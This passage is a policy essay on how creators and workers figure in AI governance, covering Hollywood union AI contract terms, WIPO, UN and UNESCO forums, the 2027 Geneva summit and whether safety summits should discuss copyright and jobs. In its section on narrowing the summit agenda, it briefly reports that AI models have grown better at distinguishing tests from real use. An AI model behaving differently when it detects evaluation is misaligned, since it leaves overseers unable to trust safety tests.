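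This would help the call-centre agent a lot, but it would do almost nothing for a freelance composer who loses a commission to a music generator. His client has bought something cheaper, and no employer has used AI to make a decision about him.

A union federation can't introduce a bill in Parliament, so the TUC needed the government or a member of Parliament to introduce its draft, which has not become law. But the draft gave unions a specific text to argue from, which the signatories of the 2023 letter to Sunak lacked.

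In January 2026 the government announced a unit on AI and the future of work, with trade unionists among its outside advisers. Ministers need not act on their advice. That June the government published plans by six independent "AI Champions" to speed up AI adoption in particular sectors, including the creative industries. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) describes their approach as "pro-worker", but its outline of the plans gives unions no role.

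### Bargaining in Hollywood

Creative workers have obtained their most detailed rules on AI through collective bargaining. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike that July and settled in November.

The writers' contract stopped studios from using AI to reduce what they owe a writer, but did not ban AI. Without such a rule, a studio could generate a poor screenplay, hire a writer to repair it and pay only the fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, therefore, AI is not a writer and its output doesn't count as source material when the parties work out pay and credits, according to the Writers Guild of America East. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports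 that studios can't require a writer to use AI and that a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.

The two sides did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The guild reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibited this. In the 2026 renewal, which runs until May 2030, it kept the 2023 rules and won a right to information. According to the WGA, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This gives the guild limited information about training data, and it comes from the studio that licenses the scripts rather than the developer that copies them. The guild can't veto the deal, and the studio doesn't have to agree to pay writers.

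The negotiators had to divide their attention between AI and other subjects. The guild's key focus in 2026 was its health fund, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the first summary of the contract as "fairly light" on AI.

The actors gained more in 2026. Most of their rules concern digital replicas of real performers. The table compares the main rules, as set out in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are further payments that performers receive when a studio reuses a production.

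| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage, without a scan | Coverage not explicit | Same protection as a replica made from a scan |
| Digital changes to a performance | No new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same rule, but only a script the actor had received by the time of filming counts |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent needed, fee open to negotiation | Consent needed, at least the daily minimum rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
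| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed on productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Synthetic character in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | Producers also commit to using one only if it adds "significant additional value" |

A synthetic character looks like a real actor but doesn't copy anyone in particular. Because there is nobody whose consent is needed, SAG-AFTRA negotiated a general preference for human performers instead. Producers must show that a synthetic character adds "significant additional value" even compared with a digital replica, for which a real actor would have to consent and be paid. This is hard to show if the two technologies can do much the same things. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

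The union can take violations to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed to accept. Under the 2026 contract, it can ask for more than the actor would have been paid. If a studio wrongly gave a synthetic character a part for which an actor would have earned $5,000, and the arbitrator could award only that amount, breaking the rule would cost the studio no more than obeying it. The contract also bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work. This protects the union's ability to bargain, since a strike has little force if studios can keep filming with replicas of the actors.

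Some clauses are weaker. A producer who wants to scan an actor must have an "articulable business reason", but does not have to volunteer it. The actors' right to hear about training licences applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for use in a commercial AI system open to the public. Under this clause, a studio could train a private model on its own films without notifying the union. Amazon, which makes films and develops AI, would not have to notify the union either if its film business supplied performances to its AI division.

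The contracts bind only those who signed them. An AI developer that copies scripts from the internet owes the writers nothing under the guild's agreement. The writers would have to rely on copyright law, but the studio usually owns the copyright. Camera crews and editors bargain separately, and actors outside the American union's contracts depend on their own unions or laws.

### Whom do unions speak for?

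Only about one in five employees in Britain belongs to a union, and about one in ten in the United States. Even members often don't vote. SAG-AFTRA's members approved the 2026 contract by 91 per cent, but turnout was only 19 per cent. Among the writers, 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 after the 2023 strike, according to Screen Daily. Members who didn't vote may have been content, but low turnout makes it harder for a union leader at a summit to claim to know what workers want.

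Unions may also protect people who already have jobs at the expense of everyone else. Under the rule on dubbing, for example, an actor in Los Angeles can now refuse to let a studio dub her voice into Spanish with AI, or ask for money to allow it. The voice actor in Madrid who used to dub her has no say under that contract and loses the work if the Los Angeles actor agrees. Viewers also have an interest, because cheap dubbing could bring films to audiences whose languages studios now ignore. A young filmmaker who can't afford a full cast might see a strong preference for human actors as a barrier.

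Sofia Scasserra, an Argentine researcher and union adviser, told a UNI Global Union meeting that in many parts of the world only unions were campaigning to protect workers as AI spreads. She acknowledged that many of the changes are happening where no unions exist, but argued that the global movement could lobby for those workers too. In an interview published as Context's *Q&A*, Hoffman has also called for shorter hours, higher wages and new skills, which would give workers a share of the gains from AI without keeping it out.

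The reply is convincing when unions campaign for general rules. Convention 193 protects platform workers whether or not they have joined a union, and the TUC's bill would cover non-members too. The reply is less convincing when one group of workers negotiates its own contract. SAG-AFTRA had no mandate from voice actors in Madrid and no duty to protect their jobs, so those actors would need their own contract or a law in Spain.

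## What will the 2027 Geneva summit and the UN bodies offer rights holders?

The ILO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) are both based in Geneva, so governments already discuss jobs and copyright in the city where the next summit will meet. But neither subject is guaranteed a place on the programme, and the Swiss hosts' August 2026 description of the summit does not mention copyright, culture or employment.

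### What the Swiss have decided

The summit will take place in June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has set two priorities within the theme of innovation and trust: using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Either could cover creators, since a working market for licences would share some of AI's prosperity with them, and a novelist whose books a developer copied without asking has a reason to distrust AI. But Britain's definition of AI safety was also broad enough to include songwriters' lost income, and songwriters were still absent from the Bletchley Park summit.

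The hosts say they have kept the framework open enough to accommodate new developments, so rights holders can still ask for a session. They can send the request to Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate for the summit, a physicist who ran CERN, the particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva, until 2025. Her job includes shaping the summit's practical focus and encouraging initiatives that might result from it. In December 2026 the summit was still just over six months away. UK Music's letter to Rishi Sunak came too late to change the Bletchley programme, and a request that reaches the Swiss in June will probably be too late as well.

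The Swiss departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs are organising the summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's event listing. Creators usually deal with the justice department, which handles copyright, and the department of home affairs, which handles culture. Britain had a similar split between departments in 2023.

The most practical way for rights holders to take part may be the "Road to Geneva", a series of pre-summit events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Outside organisations can propose their own events. For example, C4DT, a research centre at Lausanne's technical university, has scheduled an approved one-day conference for 10 November on dependence on American and Chinese AI (*AI Sovereignty*). SUISA, the Swiss collecting society for songwriters, could propose a similar conference on training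 data. This would only be a side event, but SUISA could choose the speakers and invite the AI developers who were missing from the copyright round table in Paris.

The earliest consultation was harder to join. At the Swiss government's request, the ICT4Peace Foundation held an invitation-only workshop for about 40 participants in Zurich on 1 April 2026, and also collected written submissions online. In a paper published the next day, ICT4Peace (2026) asked, among other things, how the summit could make the most of Swiss values such as diversity and inclusivity. The foundation had received 55 submissions by the time it reported to the government on 13 April, according to its *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event*. The report summarises the themes without attributing comments, so a publisher that sent a submission couldn't tell whether ideas in the report came from its own letter.

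### Involving WIPO without duplicating it

On 6 May Swiss officials explained their plans at an online workshop with more than 65 participants. The organisers included the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, campaign groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy. GNI's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that the officials intended to engage the international organisations based in Geneva, including WIPO and the ILO. They also wanted to avoid duplicating existing forums, such as the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and AI for Good, an annual event run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

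Involving WIPO and avoiding duplication are easy to combine if WIPO only sends a speaker, but the two aims may conflict when officials choose the subjects. WIPO's involvement is a reason to discuss copyright at the summit, while avoiding duplication is a reason to leave it to WIPO, as the British organisers argued in 2023. There is no sign that the Swiss have used this argument against copyright, since the forums they named are general AI meetings rather than WIPO's committees. Officials with a crowded agenda could still use it to leave copyright out.

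The hosts could also involve WIPO without hearing from any rights holders, because WIPO works for its member governments. A WIPO official could explain to ministers how collective licensing works, but couldn't agree to anything on songwriters' behalf or say what price they would accept. Unlike at WIPO, unions have votes of their own at the ILO, but its staff can't bargain for them either.

In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). If the Swiss apply this to copyright, they will need to invite creators' organisations as well as WIPO.

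### What WIPO can and cannot do

WIPO's members can negotiate copyright treaties, which bind the countries that join them. But they usually look for consensus, which can take decades. They began discussing a treaty on broadcasters' rights in 1998 and had not concluded one more than 25 years later. WIPO can't order an AI developer to buy a licence, and it doesn't decide whether a developer has broken a country's copyright law. Rights holders' organisations can attend its committees and speak as observers, but only governments make decisions.

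Three parts of WIPO deal with AI and copyright, and they differ a lot in who can take part. The table draws on WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* and *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*.

| Part of WIPO | Who takes part | What it does about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights | Governments, with observers | Holds information sessions on AI and copyright; can discuss new international rules |
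| Global Forum on IP and AI | Anyone, free of charge, in person or online | Discusses law and policy once a year; has no power to set rules |
| AI Infrastructure Interchange | Technical experts who meet privately, plus a public annual meeting | Compares technical tools; sets no policy or legal standards |

The Global Forum met for the first time on 9 and 10 November 2026. WIPO's introduction to it describes a singer who discovers that an AI system has trained on her recordings and replicated her voice without her consent or payment. According to TMTPost's *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a Chinese news report, WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, asked in his opening speech how to create effective arrangements for licensing and payment between creators, AI developers and the public. None of the four summits has put the question so directly in its declaration. But the forum can't make rules on this,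 which remains the job of the standing committees.

The forum, which was about the effects of AI on human creativity, was much easier to attend than a summit, at least online. WIPO gave priority to its members and observers and didn't sponsor travel or support visa applications. It announced in its invitation that AI would interpret the meeting into seven languages, and warned of delays and "unnatural intonations". AI interpretation makes it easier for an author in São Paulo to follow the debate in Portuguese, but it also replaces work that human interpreters would normally do.

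The AI Infrastructure Interchange, which WIPO launched in March 2026, deals with tools that connect a work to its owner, such as identification codes, watermarks and metadata (information attached to a file). These tools could help the songwriter with forty songs. If the copies of her lyrics on the fan website carried a code that led to her publisher, a developer could find out whom to pay, or respect a reservation the publisher had made. The code would not oblige the developer to do either.

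Technical work can still matter legally if a law or a code refers to it. For instance, an agreement among the Interchange's experts could help make a form of metadata one of the standards that signatories of the EU's code of practice must respect. Some creators may have mixed feelings about this, since one of their best arguments against an opt-out is that it doesn't work in practice. If engineers make it work, governments will find it easier to adopt one, and authors who want developers to ask first will have to argue from principle.

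The International Authors Forum spoke at the Interchange's launch, according to Barone, in *IAF Intervention at WIPO's AIII Launch*. Creators can also apply to join the Interchange's expert network, as WIPO's *AIII Technical Exchange Network* explains, but applicants need technical expertise and must work in English. A record label with its own data engineers can meet these conditions much more easily than a poets' association. The network meets in private, but governments and observers could comment on the experts' work at the public annual meeting, which WIPO scheduled for 11 November, according to its *AIII Annual Meeting*.

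### Creators at the UN's Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly created it for governments and others to discuss cooperation and exchange experience (United Nations, 2026). Its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, as the Dialogue doesn't negotiate a declaration. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

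Formally, organisations outside government had a stronger position than at any of the summits. They could apply to co-chair the thematic discussions with governments, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. In the session on AI's social, economic and cultural effects, the chairs promised to alternate between governments and other organisations and to limit everyone's speaking time. But the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, shows that seventeen governments made statements from the floor, compared with only five speakers from companies, research bodies and civil society. The chairs called at least seven more such organisations, including the environmental group WWF and an AI body of the Indian trade association Nasscom, but nobody came to the lectern.

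Some speakers may not have known it was their turn. Five civil society coalitions later asked the UN to tell speakers explicitly when it put them on the list, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). If so, the UN could easily correct the problem before the next Dialogue.

No union or creators' organisation spoke in this session, but two government representatives raised creators' concerns. The Philippine delegate said rules for the creative sector must deal with "recognition, consent, attribution, and fair remuneration", and that creative works should not be merely raw material for technology. Guilherme Patriota, a Brazilian ambassador, said AI was misappropriating creators' data and that the UN could reach a fair understanding on the subject. The president of Estonia, Alar Karis, who had also spoken at the copyright round table in Paris, by contrast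 wanted AI systems to learn modern Estonian from books and newspapers. He said a leading newspaper had recently given an Estonian institution access to its articles from the 19th century to the present. Karis mentioned "IP issues" but not whether anyone had paid the newspaper or its journalists.

The outcome barely reflects these remarks. The co-chairs found emerging agreement in four areas, which are AI's benefits and wider effects, the gaps between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these areas, and the text mentions "cultural" effects but not creators or copyright. The speakers also asked for little that the co-chairs could easily have adopted, since the Philippine statement listed four principles without proposing a specific next step.

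Patriota may be more useful to creators in his other role, as chair of a UN working group on data governance. The group has 27 members from governments and 27 from outside government. By July it had a first draft of a report, which Patriota expected to send to a UN commission in April 2027 and then to the General Assembly. The group's members therefore have a text to change, unlike the Dialogue's speakers. Patriota wanted a framework that would share the benefits of data fairly with the people who produced it. Such a framework could support a claim for payment, although the report would be advisory and the group had not yet agreed on all its subjects.

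Creators had better-known representatives at AI for Good, which the ITU held in Geneva the same week. *Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* describes a panel on which the singer John Legend, a Universal Music executive and an executive from the chip maker Nvidia discussed how to pay artists fairly. ITU's *Arts in the spotlight at AI for Good* describes another session, on creativity and ownership, which included WIPO and covered subjects including copyright, journalism, music and creative labour. The panels attracted attention, but governments were not negotiating there. The 2027 summit is due to run alongside AI for Good, so the Swiss could easily leave copyright to that event and still be correct in saying that creators were represented in Geneva that week.

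### UNESCO's role

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a more explicit mandate for creators. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence asks governments to assess how AI affects intellectual property owners whose works developers use for training. Governments recognised this issue when they adopted the recommendation, a year before ChatGPT appeared. But the recommendation isn't binding, and assessing the harm doesn't commit a government to compensating the owners.

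Creators have a more formal role under a UNESCO treaty, the 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. Its parties acknowledge "the fundamental role of civil society" and must encourage civil society to participate actively in their work on cultural diversity. Cultural organisations can attend meetings of the treaty's governing bodies as observers and contribute to discussions, but governments make the decisions. A musicians' federation can therefore argue regularly that AI threatens music in smaller languages, without first persuading a new host that culture is relevant to AI.

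The main difficulty is that the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, never joined the convention. In July 2025 it also announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. UNESCO can help creators persuade culture ministers in countries such as France and Senegal, but it offers them little access to the American government.

UNESCO has also supported wider participation in AI governance. In opening remarks at a Geneva meeting just after the UN Dialogue, UNESCO and the Swiss foreign ministry both conveyed that such participation "cannot be an afterthought", according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They were referring to civil society as a whole and did not promise artists seats.

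### What better access would mean for a small association

At the May workshop, participants suggested several ways to make the Geneva summit more open. Four would matter particularly to a small authors' association: money for travel, a formal role in setting the agenda, published accounts of how the organisers used submissions, and a register of commitments. In their August announcement, the hosts promised consultations but none of these four measures.

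Suppose a small association in Accra has an income of €20,000 a year (an invented example). A week in Geneva costs €2,500, an eighth of that income. Also attending the second UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and WIPO's next forum, at the same cost per trip, would bring the total to more than a third.

Swiss funding for travel would remove one of these costs, and help with visas would matter just as much. But the association would still need an invitation. It might also have trouble qualifying for the money, since the workshop participants asked for funding for "civil society". Authors' associations are non-profit bodies that defend their members' commercial interests, so an official could reasonably class them as either civil society or business. Unless the Swiss say that organisations of individual creators are eligible, the money might go only to human-rights and digital-policy groups.

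A formal role in setting the agenda could help rights holders more than attendance alone, because the host has so far chosen the subjects. The participants wanted civil society to help decide what the summit discusses, and pointed to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting whose working groups continue between its annual sessions. Such groups would suit a federation with full-time policy staff. The two part-time employees in Accra could hardly follow one all year, so they would probably depend on a larger body such as the International Authors Forum.

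Civil society might not choose copyright anyway. Human rights came first in every regional group at the workshop, and GNI's account of their priorities doesn't mention copyright. African participants did object to companies taking data from communities without consent, which is similar to an objection authors might make about their books. Transparency about training data could bring civil society and rights holders together. In July the five coalitions asked for transparency obligations to cover "training corpora", the collections of material on which developers train models. But they also supported open data and open AI models, so an association that wants developers to pay for its members' novels would have to negotiate with them over what "open" should include.

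The easiest proposal to carry out is for the organisers to publish how they used people's submissions. If the association asked for a session on training data, the Swiss could reply in public that they had accepted the idea, referred it to WIPO or rejected it for lack of time. A refusal with a reason would help the association decide whether to revise its request, approach another government or spend its money elsewhere. Public replies would also make influence easier to prove, since anyone could compare the request with the final programme. Replying to the 55 submissions from the spring would take an official a few days. Individual replies would be a much larger job for the UN Dialogue, which received about 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

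A register of commitments would list each promise with the name of the organisation responsible and a deadline. Participants also suggested reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The register would help the association only if it included a promise relevant to authors. Suppose a developer promised in Geneva to publish its main sources of books by the end of 2027. On 1 January 2028, the association could look for the list, check whether its members' publishers were on it, and complain publicly if the developer had missed the deadline. Without such a promise, the register would mostly help others, such as researchers waiting for the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi.

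Companies might also promise less if they knew someone would check. Authors would lose little, because a vague promise to respect creativity gives them almost nothing to enforce. They would gain more from one modest promise with a deadline, such as a working contact address for copyright complaints by September, provided the developer responded to them.

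## Should AI safety summits take up copyright and work?

The hosts of the Geneva summit would have to put authors' concerns on the agenda before companies could promise authors anything there, and many people who work on AI safety oppose this. Campaigners often ask summits to take up copyright and employment together. The two should be considered separately, because some of the people who want summits to concentrate on advanced AI also want them to discuss jobs.

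### What counts as a safety problem

The UK government's 2023 guide counts economic harm as a safety matter but leaves it to other forums. Rights holders can fairly say that its definition of safety includes them. But the definition covers any harm to anyone, even bad tax advice from a chatbot, so it can't help a host choose an agenda. Britain used this definition and still put frontier models first, so rights holders would also have to persuade hosts to give their concerns priority.

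The definition also leaves unclear what makes a loss a harm. If an older songwriter loses commissions to a talented newcomer, few people expect a government to prevent it. She would lose the same income if the commissions went to an AI model, so she needs a further reason why governments should step in. She might argue that the developer copied her songs without permission, which is a copyright claim, or that the change came too fast for her to find other work, which is an employment claim, but governments disagree about both.

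Others object that the narrow meaning of safety underrates harm to individuals. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* quotes a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" It may well be, but an insurer can restore his cover once someone finds the mistake, while nobody can recall an engineered virus. The number of people at risk and the chance of undoing the damage are reasonable grounds for putting some harms first.

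### Why the safety report dropped copyright and kept jobs

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had a separate section on copyright, which was removed from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
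|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Copyright | A section among the "systemic risks" | No section; unlicensed data comes up in a passage on developers' secrecy |
| Employment | A section among the "systemic risks" | A section among the "systemic risks" |

Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to concentrate on risks where uncertainty is high and to complement other work, such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. But that panel is not required to take up copyright.

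Employment probably stayed in scope because AI's effect on jobs depends on how capable it becomes. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree, in part over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Copyright disputes depend much less on how capable AI becomes.

The distinction is not entirely consistent. Some of the evidence on jobs in the 2026 edition concerns early chatbots that would no longer count as frontier AI. One study found that four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. The report therefore still covers freelance writers as workers who lose income, but hardly at all as owners of what they write. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear overall effect on employment, while several other studies found fewer jobs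 for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Rights holders had little part in either edition. Shutterstock, which licenses photographs, was among the industry reviewers in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. Neither edition names a union or an association of creators among its reviewers. The 2026 edition lists Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, under civil society.

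### The case for inviting creators and workers

The open letter that the TUC and its allies sent in 2023 relied on the democratic idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the principle of affected interests in *After the Revolution?* (1970). He thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, though less compelling than it first looks. Bengio applied a similar idea to AI in the 2025 edition, which points out that the word "safety" does not specify whose safety is at stake. The report argues that assessing safety requires the groups that AI affects as well as scientists.

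Working out whom a decision affects is a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this depends on what a meeting decides, which in turn depends on its agenda and on who attends. Organisers, however, have to send invitations before they know the outcome. Goodin concluded that the principle of including everyone affected, taken seriously, would include almost everybody. The agenda at Bletchley Park included biological attacks, which threaten songwriters no more than other people, so the agenda gave songwriters no special claim to one of about 100 places.

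In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offered a more practical version, in which people have influence in proportion to their stake. A songwriter has much more at stake than a bus driver when ministers discuss training data, but not when they discuss viruses. This is a good reason to invite creators to a session on training data, but it doesn't show that the summit should hold one.

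A host could reply that governments already represent songwriters at the summit. This is a fair answer if ministers weigh creators' interests against those of AI companies, but a weaker one if they are also hoping for the companies' data centres, as Australia's ministers were in 2026. A host that also invites AI companies has accepted that governments can't speak for everyone.

Rights holders may also know things that ministers need to hear. Bengio's 2025 edition credits affected communities with "unique insights into likely risks". It also reports that about 60 per cent of popular datasets on widely used sharing sites had wrong or missing licence information. A music publisher could correct some of those entries, because it knows which songs it owns and whom it has licensed to use them. But ministers can do very little with such corrections. Engineers and licensing staff need them, and WIPO's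 technical network seems a better place to find those people. Rights holders can also contribute expertise to a summit in writing, as Shutterstock did with its comments on the 2025 report.

Many campaigners thought that AI companies had too much influence at Bletchley Park. CSIS reports that some saw the summit's narrow scope as a sign that powerful corporations had taken over the idea of AI safety, and that advocates wanted as much influence as technical staff. Rights holders would be a useful counterweight because they have lawyers, money and famous supporters, and are willing to sue.

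But they would be a counterweight on only some subjects. A record label disagrees with a developer about permission and price, but it has no particular reason to press for stricter tests of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Once the label has licensed its catalogue, it may earn more when the developer grows. Groups with no commercial interest in AI are more reliable critics on safety, while creators and workers are better placed to challenge companies' claims about how AI affects their livelihoods.

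### Would disclosure help both authors and safety researchers?

Creators and safety researchers look most like allies on training data. The 2025 edition of the safety report says that fear of copyright lawsuits discourages developers from revealing their data, which makes independent safety research harder. The 2026 edition adds that secrecy can hide the use of unlicensed works. It also cites research showing that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats or how to generate images of child abuse. Both groups therefore want to know more about the data developers use, though creators are looking for unlicensed works and safety researchers for harmful material.

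| | Copyright owner | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Particular works | Dangerous, abusive or biased material, whoever owns it |
| Detail needed | Titles or web addresses, and where the developer got each copy | The material itself, and what the developer filtered out |
| Who should see it | Owners, and courts if there is a dispute | A trusted research team or government institute |
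| Need for publication | High, because owners can't ask about copying they don't suspect | Low, and publication could lead people to dangerous material |

Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that include the songwriter's lyrics and papers on dangerous viruses. If it publishes the web addresses it copied from, her publisher can see that the fan site was among them. A biosecurity researcher can see that the journals were too, but not whether the developer removed the laboratory methods before training. If the developer instead lets a government institute search the data in confidence, the researcher finds out whether the methods were removed, but the songwriter learns nothing about her lyrics.

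The two groups can even hinder each other. If every title on a list might lead to a claim for payment, a developer has a reason to show researchers less. The developer could give researchers confidential access instead, but rights holders would gain nothing from that. Many website owners have blocked AI companies' crawlers, and Bengio warns in the 2025 edition that such barriers also hinder academic researchers and web archives.

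Owners and researchers both need developers to record where each document came from and what they did to it. UK Music asked for something close to this in 2023, an auditable record of the music used in training. A developer could use one good record to prepare a list for owners and a searchable sample for researchers. Governments could therefore ask companies at a summit to keep such records without first agreeing on who may see them. The claim that disclosure serves both purposes holds for keeping records, but is much less convincing for publishing them.

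### The case for a narrow agenda

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* makes the fullest case for a narrow summit. Its thirty authors, who may not all agree with every recommendation, include Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees. The memo argues that no other forum is devoted to the most capable AI systems, while the OECD, the G7 and the UN already discuss most other AI issues. It recommends keeping advanced AI at the centre and letting hosts add other subjects.

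The urgency of AI risks is a strong reason to keep the summits focused on safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes such tests less reliable. If ministers and the heads of AI companies meet for only a day or two a year, it is hard to justify spending that time on royalties.

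The New Delhi summit lasted six days, but time is scarce in the closed sessions and in the months when a few officials negotiate the text. Spending 45 minutes on records of training data would take up an eighth of a six-hour closed session, a real but perhaps acceptable loss of time. A negotiation over who must pay whom for training could easily take all six hours without reaching an answer.

Urgency is one reason to discuss employment at the summits. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reports that after the Paris summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "economic transitions" among the subjects that should be central next time. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), which calls for summits to return to advanced AI, also argues that if AI progresses as fast as many people expect, retraining will be "a drop in the bucket" and governments will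 need far more ambitious policies.

A summit could also help workers by obtaining data that the ILO can't easily get. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of data linking AI use to jobs as a major gap in the evidence, and AI companies hold much of that data. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in New Delhi, told Transformer that he wanted companies to share it so that governments could plan training. The companies promised to publish some of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, told Fortune (2026) it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety.

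Supporters of a narrow agenda also argue that rival states can agree more easily on a few subjects. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because its scope was clear. Lucia Velasco, one of the memo's lead authors, asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has no advanced AI of its own.

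Velasco's question is about the number of countries, not the number of subjects. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique made a similar point about numbers of countries when she told Davies that texts drafted by many countries often end in "platitudes". A meeting of ten governments could discuss both bioweapons and training data. More subjects can help, because a government that gives way on one may gain on another. But copyright would be awkward to add. The 2025 safety report lists different rules in the United States, the EU, Japan, Israel and Singapore, and none of these governments would want to rewrite its law at a two-day meeting. In New Delhi, governments settled for a phrase about respecting national laws.

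The British government argued in 2023 that issues with their own institutions should stay there. Copyright law is national, and WIPO already hosts international negotiations on it. But biological weapons have had their own treaty since the 1970s, and Britain still put biological misuse on the agenda. CSIS cited that treaty as a reason to expect agreement on the subject at Bletchley Park. Whether the existing institution can get what it needs matters more. WIPO can discuss exceptions and licences without a summit, but neither it nor the ILO can make a developer open its records. Developers attend the summits, and governments have already persuaded them to make promises there.

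### Did broader summits push safety aside?

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer shortly before the New Delhi summit that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". The organisers had set up seven working groups, which they called chakras. Miailhe said a good consultant would have told them to push one thing, or maybe two. He and Velasco both helped write the memo in favour of a narrow core, so their comments to Transformer are not independent support for it.

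Several others made similar complaints. Davies reports that Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity" and that Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, considered the declaration a step backwards. Tegmark's institute had urged countries not to sign it, according to CSIS. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, noted that the New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI altogether. It also found that the companies' promises focused much less on severe risks than their promises in Seoul had. Cyrus Hodes, Miailhe's co-founder, complained in New Delhi that "the word safety keeps missing from the title", Asianet Newsable reports.

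Singh rejected the criticism. He told Transformer that the safety of frontier models was still "on the table", with a working group led by Brazil and Japan, but that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true". In *The Paris AI Summit*, the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, though they too called the summit a missed opportunity.

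Severe risks clearly received less attention in Paris and New Delhi than at the first two summits, but it is much less clear that the attention shifted to creators and workers. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither copyright nor job losses. Brookings argues that sessions on "solidarity" and "societal impact" were never truly central to the series and now seem to have been "fully sidelined". Davies reports that David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute was also disappointed by the Paris declaration because it said too little about harms already happening.

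The Seoul summit is the best evidence that a wider agenda need not weaken safety commitments. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and ministers discussed job security and copyright, yet 16 companies made the most specific safety promises of the series there. Adding subjects did little harm while the meeting stayed small. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Seoul had the same 28 participants as Bletchley and much the same format.

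Paris and New Delhi were much larger, and both hosts wanted investment. In Paris, President Macron advertised France's plentiful electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and Davies describes corporate side events and a DJ. Singh named "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" as one of the New Delhi summit's goals. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls that summit a monument to India's AI ambitions, and TIME judged that both summits were as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) agree that the original idea of a safety summit has become diluted, and describe each summit as a "complex tussle" involving the host's ambitions and the AI industry.

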